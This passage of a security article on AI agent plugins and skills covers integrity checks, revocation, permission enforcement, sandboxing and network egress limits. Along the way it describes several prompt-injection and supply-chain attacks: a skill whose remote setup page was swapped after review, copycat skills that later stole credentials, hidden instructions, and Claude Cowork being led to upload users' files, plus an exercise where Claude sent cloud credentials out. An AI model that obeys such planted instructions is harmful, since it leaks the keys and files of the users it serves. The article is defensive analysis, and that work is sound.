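Administrators could easily have missed all of this. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number (the public identifier for a vulnerability), and none of the four vendors had published an advisory, according to reporting that Digital Matters cites. Many companies decide what to update by checking their software against lists of CVEs, which wouldn't have included this flaw.

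AIR has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells plugin vetting, and its report states that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected. But OpenAI's changelog also explicitly describes the missing check, so readers don't have to rely on AIR alone.

Checking a downloaded package's digest establishes what the host downloaded, which may differ from what it runs next month. In Claude Code, a plugin's hooks run with the user's full rights, so a hostile hook could rewrite other files in the package after the check. To verify what it runs, a host should recompute the digest each time it loads the plugin and keep the verified copy where the plugin can't write to it. The plugin's settings and saved data then need a separate folder, because they change during normal use.

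### A skill that passed every check

Verifying the package after download would not have stopped AIR's earlier experiment. In June 2026, Hoffman and Nevo described a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which they said took less than an hour to prepare. Its stated purpose was to interview a user about their brand and then generate a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found no malicious code in the skill's instruction file. The file contained instructions for the agent to follow setup documentation on an outside website. The address looked like Google's, but AIR controlled it. After the skill passed the marketplace's review, AIR changed the page's content.

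Constantin (2026) reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried, including scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, had marked the skill safe. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram and says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The instructions that replaced the reviewed ones were harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

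Hoppe separated AIR's claims from what the public record could confirm. The submission, the review and the file were all visible on GitHub, but the count of 26,000 agents is AIR's own.

The scanners' results were, in a sense, correct, because the package they examined contained nothing malicious. Its digest would have been the same on the day of the review and the day the page changed. A more sensitive scanner wouldn't obviously have done better, because, as Hoppe shows, an honest author writing a guide to a new programming kit would give much the same instructions. The only thing wrong with the skill was who owned the website, and a reviewer would have had to know Google's real address to notice.

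AIR's later study, *SkillJacking*, examined skills that people were already using. By AIR's count, 925 of these skills were compromised through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

File checks help protect users when someone takes over a skill's repository. If a user's host verifies a pin, the user stays on the old version whatever the new owner publishes. This protection ends when the user accepts an update. Someone who first installs the skill after the takeover has no such protection unless a reviewer had recorded a digest of the earlier version.

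A signature helps against a takeover only if the new owner can't use the signing key. Many projects let an automated job in the repository build and sign each release. Whoever takes over the repository can run that job and produce a release with a valid signature and accurate provenance. The signature alone doesn't show that ownership has changed, but a host could check for that before accepting an update.

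### How common malicious skills are

Figures from two 2026 investigations don't establish what share of the skills in use is malicious. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills that people submitted to the file-scanning service. Some people submit files because they look suspicious, and others submit whole collections as a routine precaution, so the sample isn't random. The malicious share among submissions could be well above or below the share on users' machines.

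A skill can contain hidden instructions, the subject VirusTotal covers. The model receives this text, but a person looking at the file in the usual way doesn't see it. A reviewer should therefore inspect the exact characters that the host will pass to the model, rather than a formatted page. If the reviewer overlooks hidden text, a digest only guarantees that users receive that same text.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) summarises an investigation of skills.sh, Vercel's public registry, by the security research group Zenity Labs. Attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but once they had many downloads, the attackers added instructions to steal passwords, access keys and other credentials.

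One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity stressed that these were not unique users, so one person or automated system may account for many of them. The figure also doesn't separate installs made before the harmful instructions arrived from those made after. The researchers found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that they believe attackers were holding for later use. TechRadar doesn't report how many skills Zenity examined or how they were chosen, so it's unclear what share of them were malicious or dangerous.

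The Zenity findings are more useful as evidence of how attackers work. Attackers were willing to publish a harmless plugin and wait, so a plugin's first version is a poor guide to later ones. A marketplace that reviews new listings carefully but lets updates through is checking plugins before these attackers have added anything harmful.

### Ways to keep a review valid

Checking the files after download, and again at load, is the easiest way to catch a mismatch. It takes a fraction of a second for a typical plugin and needs no cooperation from other companies once the host has a trustworthy digest. Its main drawback is that people may expect too much from it. It would have stopped the attack in *Plugin4Shell* but done nothing about `brand-landingpage`.

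The usual proposal for cases like that skill is a closed package, which has to contain all the code and instructions it will use. AIR would have had to copy the setup guide into the skill, where a reviewer could read it and the digest would cover it. The package would also have to include its libraries or list the digest of each one, and the host would refuse any library that didn't match.

A closed package is hard to keep current. The documentation for a new programming kit may change every week, and the author would have to publish a new version and wait for another review each time. Reviewers would also struggle to tell from a skill's text whether it follows the rule, because a web address might be a source of instructions, a source of data, or a link meant for a person. Some plugins can't be closed at all. The invoice plugin has to fetch invoices from `api.ledger.example`, and text in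 an invoice can influence a model much as text in a manual can. The rule still seems worth applying to code and setup instructions in a plugin that can pay money, because an outdated guide is a smaller risk than one a stranger can rewrite. A marketplace that applied it to every skill would lose many useful ones.

Reviewing every update addresses attackers who wait until a plugin has been approved before adding malicious code. Cursor's staff already read each update before releasing it, and an example from ordinary software is encouraging. In November 2026, WordPress, which makes software for running websites, blocked malicious releases of six plugins before they became available (The Hacker News, *WordPress Blocks Six Backdoored WP Connect Plugins Before Malicious Releases Go Live*, 2026). The releases contained backdoors that would have let an attacker run code of their choice. Because each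 release was checked before distribution, no site had to clean up after the malicious ones.

The main objection to repeated review is the labour. A list with one digest per file can reduce it by showing the reviewer which files changed since the last approved version. If only the panel's stylesheet is different, the reviewer can skip the worker. Another objection is delay. Holding each new version for a few days gives other people time to notice a problem, but it delays urgent security fixes. A marketplace therefore needs a faster route for those fixes, and attackers will try to use it.

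Reviewing a remote page, even repeatedly, cannot establish what an agent will receive, because the server can send the agent a different page.

Revocation is meant for cases that the checks above miss. Removing a plugin from a catalogue prevents new installations but does not affect existing ones. TechRadar reports that Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity identified, but that people who had already installed them remained at risk until they deleted the files themselves. Removal can also be slow. The instruction file of AIR's test skill was still available in a public GitHub repository when Hoppe wrote about it on 23 September, three months after AIR had publicly explained what the skill was.

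A *revocation list* lets hosts block plugins that are already installed. The marketplace publishes a signed list of digests it no longer trusts, and each host checks the list before loading a plugin. An attacker can evade a listed digest by changing one character of the plugin's code and publishing again, so the list should also allow entries for a publisher's key or a repository. Such an entry may also disable the publisher's harmless plugins.

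The list also has to be current. An attacker who can interrupt a company's connection to the marketplace could leave its hosts with last week's list. The marketplace can give each list an expiry date, and hosts could refuse to load any plugin after that date. This would block the attack, but it would also stop the company's work whenever the marketplace had an outage. Refusal is probably right for a plugin that can pay invoices, while a warning would be enough for a skill that formats meeting notes.

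The common Agent Plugins format could make revocation easier, because one digest could identify a harmful plugin in every host. But the hosts would have to agree on how to compute the digest and share their revocation lists, and version 1.0 of the format requires neither.

Revoking a plugin doesn't undo what it has already done. If the invoice worker has copied the company's access key, disabling the plugin doesn't delete the copy, so the company has to replace the key.

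### One changed file in the invoice plugin

Suppose a reviewer approves version 1.4.0 of the invoice plugin on Monday and signs a statement containing its digest. The company's administrator pins the installation to that digest. On Thursday, somebody with access to the publisher's repository adds a line to the `check-invoice` skill telling the agent to accept a supplier's new bank details if an email confirms them, but leaves the version number unchanged.

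On Friday the company's host downloads the plugin. Before it opens the manifest or runs any installation script, it computes the digests and compares them with the approved ones (the values here are invented and shortened):

```
File                             Approved   Downloaded
plugin.json                      3b91...    3b91...
skills/check-invoice/SKILL.md    a07d...    e4c2...   different
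com.example.client/worker.js     58f0...    58f0...
com.example.client/panel.js      c61e...    c61e...

Whole package                    9f2c...    17ab...   different
```

The host refuses to load the plugin, so the worker doesn't start, the launcher doesn't appear in the sidebar, and the model never receives the new line. The host also stores both package digests with its record of the refusal so that someone else can repeat the comparison.

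Loading the three unchanged files without the skill would be a mistake, because the reviewer judged the files as a set. Without `check-invoice`, the agent would still have the `pay_invoice` tool but no instructions for comparing an invoice with its purchase order.

If the host refuses to load the changed package, invoice 1187 is still due. If the host kept an earlier approved version that nobody has revoked, the company can keep using it. Otherwise the bookkeeper pays the 4,200 euros by hand. The host would also refuse the package if the publisher had only corrected a spelling mistake, because the digest shows that the file changed but not whether the change matters. Someone has to read the new line and approve a new digest. A "load anyway" button would save that effort, but it would let a busy employee overrule Monday's review on Friday afternoon.

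The host should also refuse to load the plugin if it can't finish the comparison, for instance because the reviewer's signed statement is missing or the signature doesn't verify. Security engineers call this *failing closed*. If the host loaded the plugin whenever the statement was unavailable, an attacker could bypass the check by blocking access to the statement.

If the line about bank details had been in the file on Monday and the reviewer had missed it, every digest would have matched. The host would then have loaded the skill and started the worker with whatever access it gives plugins that pass.

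## Do permissions confine a plugin's worker process?

Suppose the invoice plugin's manifest lists one requested capability, reading the company's purchase orders. The files pass the integrity check, the bookkeeper sees the capability on a permissions card, and the host starts the worker. How the host uses that manifest entry determines whether the worker can do anything besides read purchase orders.

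Some hosts only display a plugin's *declared* permissions, which tell people what the author expects the plugin to need but don't stop it from doing more. Other hosts, including Paperclip, *check* permissions whenever the worker asks the host for something. This protects things that only the host can supply, such as records in its database. But because the worker is an ordinary program, it can also open files directly through the operating system. To prevent that, the operating system or a sandbox has to *enforce* the permission by refusing the operation however the worker attempts it.

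### The same permission can be a limit or a label

Verql's *Plugin Security* tells users of the database client which permissions are enforced for every plugin and which are not. The host always checks access to stored passwords, database connections and internal message channels. Verql enforces permissions for using the network, accessing files outside the plugin's folder and starting other programs only when a plugin runs in its own process. For other plugins, it calls these permissions "advisory".

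Verql plugins that add commands or colour themes get their own process by default. Plugins that add database drivers, exporters or tools run inside Verql's main process, where they can use all the file and program functions of Node.js (the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser). So a plugin that lacks permission to start programs can still start them if it runs in the main process, but not if it runs in its own.

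Whether permissions confine a plugin can also depend on where somebody installs the host. In EmDash, a content management system for websites, a sandboxed plugin can't access files or environment variables, according to *Capabilities and security* in EmDash's documentation. If the plugin hasn't declared a capability, the object it would need to call doesn't exist. EmDash's *Plugin Sandbox* explains that when the system runs under ordinary Node.js, plugins can reach the whole file system and the server's environment variables, whatever they declared. EmDash suggests that administrators then use the declarations as a checklist for reviewing the code, since a plugin that asks for network access it doesn't need is suspicious. That is sensible, but it relies on the plugin author's honesty.

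### One request in Paperclip

Suppose the company keeps its purchase orders as Paperclip issues and the invoice worker, which runs in its own process, wants to read one. From Paperclip's reference for plugin authors, the request goes like this:

1. The worker calls a function in Paperclip's development kit. The kit turns the call into a JSON-RPC message, a standard format for calling functions in another process, and sends it to the host.
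2. The host uses a function called `getRequiredCapability` to look up which capability this kind of request needs.
3. If the plugin has the capability, the host reads the issue and returns it.
4. If the plugin doesn't have it, the host returns a `CapabilityDeniedError` instead of the issue.

The host does the lookup, so a hostile worker can't get past it by claiming a capability in the message. But the check applies only to requests that reach the host. A Paperclip worker is a Node.js program, and Node.js's own functions for opening files and starting programs call the operating system directly.

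Paperclip's *Develop a plugin locally* says of plugins installed from a local folder, "There is no sandboxing of worker code." Such a plugin shares the trust boundary of the whole running Paperclip instance. The guide recommends npm packages for real deployments because other operators can reproduce the installation, but it doesn't describe a sandbox for them either. Paperclip's instructions for plugin authors treat workers in general as trusted code. A worker can therefore probably read any file that the account running Paperclip can read, and start programs with that account's rights.

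Paperclip's *Plugin Ideas From OpenCode*, an early design report, assumes that operators install plugins for the whole instance and that "companies" are organisational records that don't isolate plugins. If the current runtime still works that way, a worker that finds another route to the data might reach the data of every company on the instance.

The separate process still has some value. The worker doesn't share the host's memory, a crash in the worker needn't bring down the server, and an operator can stop one plugin without stopping the others. An operator can also run all of Paperclip in a container or under a restricted account, but the worker then gets the same limits as the server, which needs access to much more than purchase orders.

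Phoundry, another application with JavaScript plugins, takes a similar approach and states the limitation next to its list of permissions. According to Phoundry's *Manifest and permissions reference*, permissions control the plugin interface and a set of approved host commands, and "do not sandbox community plugin JavaScript". Phoundry is strict about the manifest itself and doesn't support unknown permission names, so a typing mistake can't quietly grant something. None of that restricts code that avoids the plugin interface. (The page carries a notice that a language model generated it and that it may contain inaccuracies, so anyone relying on it should confirm the point in the source code.)

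If a host applies permissions only when it activates a plugin, they can't restrict what the plugin's code did before then. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, aims to validate a plugin's settings without running the plugin, but it may load code from trusted plugins before activation to find out what they offer.

### What each kind of isolation leaves within reach

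The place where plugin code runs sets the starting point for what it can do without asking the host.

| Where the code runs | What it can still reach | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| In the host's own process | The host's memory, including any credentials loaded there, and every file, connection and program available to the host | Very little, because the host and the plugin are one program to the operating system |
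| In a separate process | The user's files, the network and other programs, but not the host's memory directly | Host checks for requests to the host, and an operating-system sandbox for everything else |
| In a container | Files and programs inside the container, folders the host shares with it, and the network unless the host turns it off | The container's settings, and the operating-system kernel that it shares with the machine |
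| In WebAssembly | Its own memory and the functions that the host supplies | The choice of functions, and the checks inside each one |

WebAssembly is a compact code format that runs inside another program. A WebAssembly module has no built-in way to open a file or start a program, so the host must add each ability the plugin needs. Containers usually start with a working file system and network, which somebody has to restrict. Overly broad permissions can make either one unsafe. A container that shares the user's home folder exposes the files in that folder, and a WebAssembly module with a function for running commands is about as dangerous as an ordinary program.

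Samuel, a tool that installs and runs plugins, supports both. According to Samuel's documentation, a WebAssembly plugin that tries to write to a path it didn't declare gets an error code. For container plugins, the host checks requests and also starts the container without network access and with read-only folders, unless the plugin has permission for more. Those container restrictions still apply if the plugin ignores the host's interface, which is the case that Paperclip's check misses.

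WebAssembly seems the best default for a new plugin that mostly processes data. But it is a poor fit for much existing code, because many npm libraries are written to open files and connections directly. To run those libraries unchanged, a host will probably need a separate process inside an operating-system sandbox.

In the kaged project's design, a plugin's permissions confine its worker process. Under *ADR-0008*, the host starts each plugin in bubblewrap, a Linux program that restricts what a process can see, with rules generated from the capabilities in the plugin's manifest. But according to kaged's *Spec*, last amended in May 2026, the project had written the code that starts and supervises plugins but had not finished the code that generates the sandbox rules.

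Verql's sandbox for separate processes works inside Node.js. It intercepts the plugin's attempts to load the modules for accessing files, using the network and running programs, and raises an error if the plugin lacks permission. Verql's developers acknowledge that one way of loading modules still bypasses the sandbox and that compiled add-ons are another weakness. An operating-system sandbox doesn't have this problem, because its restrictions apply however the plugin loaded its code.

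*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Tencent, goes further and would remove the forbidden operations altogether. It describes an operating system that generates a separate set of functions for each agent from its manifest. An agent that didn't declare network access would have no function for making a connection, and no agent could start arbitrary programs directly. The design resembles WebAssembly's approach on a larger scale. The paper leaves the engineering open, so the design is better treated as a direction for research than as something a company could install.

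### Operations that never reach the check

Permission checks work only if every sensitive operation goes through them. A September 2026 study of skills tested whether that happens in practice. It examined instructions that act through an agent's tools rather than background workers, but the hosts it studied rely on the same kind of check. It is the most detailed evidence available on how often such checks miss something.

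In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system called TrustProbe and ran it on 11 open-source agents. TrustProbe searched the agents' source code for routes by which text from a skill could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file, and found 1,566. For each route, a language model wrote a plausible skill containing a unique marker. TrustProbe then installed the skill, ran the agent in a fresh session, and recorded whether the marker appeared in the sensitive operation. Wang and colleagues counted a case only if the marker appeared there and the operation had a visible effect, such as a changed test file.

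The 104 confirmed cases consisted of 49 command injections, 27 file disclosures, 22 file modifications, five attacker-directed network requests and one code injection. They came from permissive settings, in which agents mostly ran without asking for approval. That result alone isn't very surprising, because a user who installs a skill, tells the agent to follow it and turns off approvals has given the skill a lot of freedom to act.

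The researchers got a more useful result when they repeated the cases under the strictest settings that still let each agent run unattended. Eight agents, accounting for 89 of the 104 cases, had such settings.

| Agent | Cases under permissive settings | Cases that survived restrictive settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 22 |
| OpenCode | 17 | 0 |
| Hermes Agent | 16 | 1 |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 6 |
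| Qwen Code | 8 | 1 |
| Cline | 7 | 0 |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **89** | **31** |
| Pochi | 13 | No such settings |
| Agent Zero | 1 | No such settings |
| DB-GPT | 1 | No such settings |

In all 31 surviving cases, the operation ran without passing through an applicable permission check. In nine, the user's settings covered the operation but the agent's code never consulted them. In the other 22, the settings didn't cover the operation. The nine are more worrying for an administrator, who could see a rule forbidding the operation in the configuration and have no reason to suspect that it did nothing.

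OpenClaw accounts for 22 of the 31 surviving cases. Without it, the overall survival rate falls from 35% to 14% (9 of 65). The counts are only a rough guide to how the agents compare, because Wang and colleagues counted each route through the code separately. One missing check can therefore produce many cases if many routes lead to the same operation.

In 58 of the 89 cases, the attack did not succeed under the restrictive settings. In 40 of these, there was clear evidence that the agent had blocked the operation. In the other 18, the attack didn't happen again, perhaps because the model chose different steps that time. The restrictive settings therefore clearly worked in 45% of the 89 cases and clearly failed in 35%, and the result is unclear in the remaining 20%.

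None of the 11 agents enabled a sandbox by default, and the researchers kept that setting, so the study measures checked permissions and provides little evidence about enforced ones. The one exception was DB-GPT's built-in WebAssembly isolation for running code. Every agent used the same model, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash, and a different model might follow malicious skills more or less often.

Hosts can't solve this by blocking the operations altogether, because ordinary skills also read files and run commands. When Wang and colleagues ran 633 real skills from public sources, 25% of the 2,963 test runs used one of the routes TrustProbe had examined. The researchers don't claim that these skills were malicious. A check therefore has to consider which file a skill reads and which command it runs.

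### Flaws in the code that does the checking

A host can also put a check in the right place but implement it incorrectly. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (June 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues audited the layer of an agent that turns a model's output into actions, including the code that loads skills, runs tools and checks permissions. They started from the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and could recover usable source code for 446 of them.

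Of those 446 flaws, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The most common type, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, which lets someone do something the software should refuse. The next most common were path traversal (31), which lets a file operation escape its intended folder, and command injection (30).

Zhang and colleagues sorted the weaknesses into five categories and wrote detection rules for two code-scanning programs, Semgrep and CodeQL. The table shows the number of rules in each category. The researchers didn't publish the number of advisories in each category, so having more rules doesn't mean that a category of weakness is more common.

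| Category | Example of a flaw | Semgrep rules | CodeQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Outside text enters the agent's trusted instructions | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | Untrusted text becomes part of a command | 5 | 3 |
| Permission and isolation | A tool follows a link out of its permitted folder | 14 | 12 |
| Network and communication | A password ends up in a log | 13 | 7 |
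| Authentication and authorisation | A function accepts callers who haven't proved who they are | 9 | 4 |

Three more Semgrep rules covered flaws in web pages. The researchers wrote all the rules using advisories from before April, then tested them on 217 later ones. Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later flaws with its standard rules, and the new rules raised that to 66.8%. CodeQL's detection rate rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. The scoring was generous because any warning in a file that the developers later fixed counted as a detection.

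Results on OpenClaw's current code were much less encouraging. The two programs produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. A reviewer checked 25 from each and judged three in each set correct, a precision of 12%. At that rate, a maintainer would have to read about eight warnings to find a correct one, so the rules are more useful for an occasional audit than for checking every change.

The audit covers one product, which may have hundreds of advisories because it attracted more researchers than its competitors. These flaws had also already been fixed. Still, 446 of them are a good reason not to rely solely on a host's own check to protect the user's files from a plugin. If an operating-system sandbox surrounds the worker, its limits still apply when the host's check has a bug. But the sandbox wouldn't help where the host itself carries out the harmful operation for the worker, because in OpenClaw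 every part of the host has the same rights as the whole agent.

### Combining code analysis with sandboxes

A sandbox with fixed rules treats an operation the same way in every task, even when it is right for one task and wrong for the next. Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University (2026) tried to fix this in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* by combining sandboxes with automatic analysis of a tool's code.

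The analysis covers every way the code could run and lists its possible effects, such as writing a file or contacting a server. The list includes effects that the tool's description leaves out, but it is too broad to use alone. For example, if a tool writes to whatever path it receives, the list has to include writing to any path.

The tool's developer wraps each effect in its own small sandbox, which checks the actual path or address just before the operation. The agent's host sends a fresh set of rules with every call, such as one that allows writing only in the project folder. A second pass of the analysis checks that the developer wrapped every effect and that nothing in the tool can alter the rules before they reach the sandboxes. The host can then reject a tool with an unwrapped effect before calling it.

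Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three programming tasks. Each task had a version in which the agent did only what the user wanted and a version with an unwanted effect, such as publishing a file containing a secret key.

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
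| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six replayed sessions show that the idea can work, but they can't establish how often it would fail. The main drawback is that developers have to rewrite their tools to use the sandboxes. The analysis also works only on Rust, a language whose strict rules make programs easier to analyse. Adam and colleagues expect more false rejections in Python and in JavaScript, which Paperclip's workers use. A remote server would need special hardware or similar means to prove that it runs the analysed code. The prototype also relies on something else to supply the right rules for each call, which may be the hardest part of the problem. The paper doesn't report how much the protection slows tools down.

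A host could adopt part of this with less effort. Even a rough list of effects would show a reviewer when a worker contains code for starting programs but its manifest doesn't mention any.

### Can a host sandbox written instructions?

A skill's text has no process to confine, and the agent follows it with rights the user granted. This can make sandboxes seem useless against a malicious skill.

Findings by Wang and colleagues support part of this. Wang and colleagues read the source code of all 11 agents and found that, when a tool call arrived, none could determine whether its arguments came from a skill or from the user. Three agents factored skills into approval decisions, and all three approved more as a result. Qwen Code, for instance, adds the tools listed in a skill's `allowed-tools` field directly to its automatic approval rules.

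A host can limit what a skill's text leads an agent to do without sandboxing the text itself. If the agent's process can't open the folder with the company's access keys, a skill that tells the agent to read them will fail, however persuasive it is. Ordinary permission settings stopped the 40 blocked cases in the study this way.

Such a limit also applies to the user's own requests, so a developer who needs the agent to run commands has to leave that ability on, and every installed skill can then use it. Running separate tasks in separate sessions would help. For example, a session that handles invoices needs `pay_invoice` and the purchase orders, but not a command line.

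Hosts also make skills more influential by telling the model to follow them. When Wang and colleagues pasted the same 104 sets of instructions into the chat as ordinary messages, only 33 still worked. Part of the drop may be chance, because the researchers had selected these cases for succeeding as skills, and some would probably have failed on a second attempt in any form. Their examination of the code suggests that the rest is real. OpenClaw, for example, tells its model to check the installed skills before replying and to follow any that match. A host could soften that instruction, but that would also make honest skills less reliable.

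The objection is strongest where the harm uses only operations that the agent needs. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to read an internal service, summarise what it finds and write a report. Together, these permitted steps can still leak confidential information. The hypothetical line in `check-invoice` that marks one supplier's invoices as already matched is similar. Sandboxing can remove operations that a skill does not need, but the company depends on someone reading the skill and on the approval before payment to catch misuse of the rest.

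### The invoice worker tries to start a program

Suppose invoice 1187 arrives as a scanned image, and the invoice plugin's worker tries to start a text-recognition program already on the company's server. The plugin's manifest doesn't declare that it starts programs. The plugin's author may just have forgotten to declare this, but the host can't verify that, and a worker stealing data might make the same attempt.

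If the worker asks the host to start the program, a check like Paperclip's is enough. The host finds no matching capability and returns an error, and the program doesn't start. But the worker could also use Node.js to start the program directly, and the result then depends on where the worker runs:

- **In the host's process, or in a separate process without a sandbox,** the program starts with the rights of the server's account. The host's check never sees the attempt, and the permissions card still lists only the purchase orders.
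- **In a separate process with a module sandbox like Verql's,** the usual attempt fails when the worker tries to load the module for starting programs.
- **In a container,** the server's copy of the program is out of reach unless the host has shared it. The worker could start a copy that came with the plugin, but that copy would stay within the container's limits.
- **In WebAssembly,** the worker has no function for starting a program.

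For a plugin that can pay money, the host should stop its worker from starting new programs at the operating-system level and return a clear error, so that the worker can mark invoice 1187 as unread and process the others. The bookkeeper can then enter the 4,200 euros by hand. A pop-up asking the bookkeeper to allow the program would be a poor substitute, because they have no good way to judge the request.

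If the company wants scanned invoices to work, the publisher can declare the text-recognition program in a new version. The capability should name only that program, because a worker with general permission to start programs could start a command shell and use it to run almost anything else on the machine. The text-recognition program also has to run under the same restrictions as the worker, or the worker could use it to open off-limits files. It may be simpler to include text recognition as a library in the package, where a reviewer can examine it and the worker doesn't need to start another program.

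An administrator can use a small test plugin to find out which kind of permissions a host has. The plugin declares no capabilities and tries to start a harmless program twice, once through the host and once directly. If the direct attempt succeeds, the permissions govern a worker's requests to the host but do little to confine the worker itself.

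## Do network limits keep data from leaving?

A worker that can read the company's supplier list can leak it only if it has a way to send it out. File limits and network limits each depend on the other. According to Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox, a hijacked agent without network limits could send out the user's SSH keys, and one without file limits could alter system files to gain network access.

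Network limits also work after somebody has fooled the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so a filter looking for suspicious outside text would not have caught them. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented this.

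A list of permitted addresses can't stop data from leaving through a service on the list. Security researchers showed this with one of Anthropic's products in January 2026.

### Three ways out

The worker can open its own connections, so while it fetches invoices from `api.ledger.example`, it can contact any other server unless something outside the worker prevents it.

A remote MCP server receives whatever the agent puts in a tool's arguments. If the publisher ran `pay_invoice` on its own server, every call would send the publisher an invoice number, an amount and a payee. If the tool also had a free-text notes field, the agent could paste a page of purchase orders into it. The host makes this connection, so a sandbox around the worker has no effect on it.

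The agent may also have general web access through a fetch or search tool that came with the host. A skill can include an instruction to open a web address that contains data, much as a search page's address contains the search words. The plugin's own code never uses the network in this case, so its permissions card could list no destinations and still be accurate.

Products often control these routes separately. Claude Code's list of allowed domains for shell commands doesn't restrict its built-in WebFetch tool. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that web search and web fetch bypass the network controls in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to configure network access according to where each tool connection runs, which is a good way to find such gaps.

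### One outbound request, step by step

Hosts usually control a program's traffic with a proxy that makes connections on its behalf. This works only if the program has no other route out. On Linux, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands in a separate network namespace with no connection except through the proxy. Setting only the environment variable that tells programs to use a proxy gives much less protection, because a hostile program can ignore it.

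A careful host considers seven things about each request:

1. The proxy compares the requested host name with its list. Patterns need care: in Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not `example.com` itself. Unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, it relies on the name that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code could exploit this to reach an unlisted host.
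2. The proxy looks up the numeric address for the name. Lookups can themselves carry data out, as happened with customer records in Salesforce's Agentforce agents, according to Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. The proxy should therefore reject unlisted names before looking them up.
3. The proxy checks the resolved address, because an allowed name can point to a machine inside the company. Codex blocks local and private addresses by default. Claude Code blocks local ones but permits an allowed name to reach a private range such as 10.0.0.0/8, and before version 2.1.284 its proxy accepted any address.
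4. If the server answers with a redirect, the new destination needs all the earlier checks. A program that follows the redirect through the proxy triggers them automatically. If the host follows it instead, the host's developers have to repeat the checks in their own code.
5. The proxy can restrict the method, which indicates whether a request fetches or sends something. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, describes a "limited" mode that permits only methods meant for reading. This makes bulk uploads harder, but a read request can still carry data in its address.
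6. The proxy can cap or flag large uploads, as Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos suggests (McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*). An access key of a few dozen characters fits under any practical cap.
7. Somebody has to run the proxy, and the worker must not be able to change it. Claude Code's proxy runs outside the sandbox. A company can substitute its own, but Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and address check then no longer apply to that traffic.

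A plain list of allowed domains covers only the first of these. It doesn't check the resolved address, the method or the size, and it catches a redirect only if the new request also goes through the proxy. It also doesn't restrict which account the request uses or what the request contains.

DNS rebinding can also get around the address check: a domain's owner changes its IP address between the check and the connection. Model Context Protocol's security guidance on URLs that a host fetches during sign-in suggests reusing the IP address that passed the check. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an individual's draft that expired on 3 December, would require servers to check at the moment of connection. OpenAI calls the check in Codex best-effort and recommends adding lower-level network controls for anyone who expects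 this attack.

### Agent Plugins rules for remote servers

The Agent Plugins specification requires HTTPS for any server that isn't on the user's machine. HTTPS prevents others on the network from reading or altering a request, but the server's operator can still read all of it.

The specification also covers fixed headers, which are extra lines that a plugin's `mcp.json` can add to each request. If a server redirects the host to a different origin (another protocol, host name or port), the host must not forward those headers without the user's explicit authorisation. This rule offers limited protection because plugin authors aren't allowed to put secrets in those headers anyway. Sensitive data is more likely to be in the tool's arguments, whose contents version 1.0 doesn't restrict.

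The format leaves limits on destinations to each host, as it does with other permissions. An administrator can see from the address in `mcp.json` where the tool's arguments go first, but not where the server's operator sends them next.

### How files left Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that by default can contact only certain domains. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor showed that files could still leave. In its *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, hidden instructions in a document led the agent to upload a user's confidential files to an attacker's Anthropic account, without anyone having to approve any step. The destination check allowed the upload because it went to `api.anthropic.com`, which was on the list of permitted domains because Cowork can't work without it.

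This was a demonstration, and PromptArmor didn't report any real victims. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called it a creative workaround. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged the report without fixing the problem.

After the disclosure, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine, as Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. The company added a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. Anthropic couldn't easily make this check on its own servers, where a request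 from Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

Anthropic now regards an entry on an allow list as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain permits every function a program can reach there, which in this case included uploading files to other people's accounts. An administrator reviewing a list should therefore ask what a stranger with an account at each service could receive through it. In its documentation, Anthropic warns about broad domains such as `github.com`.

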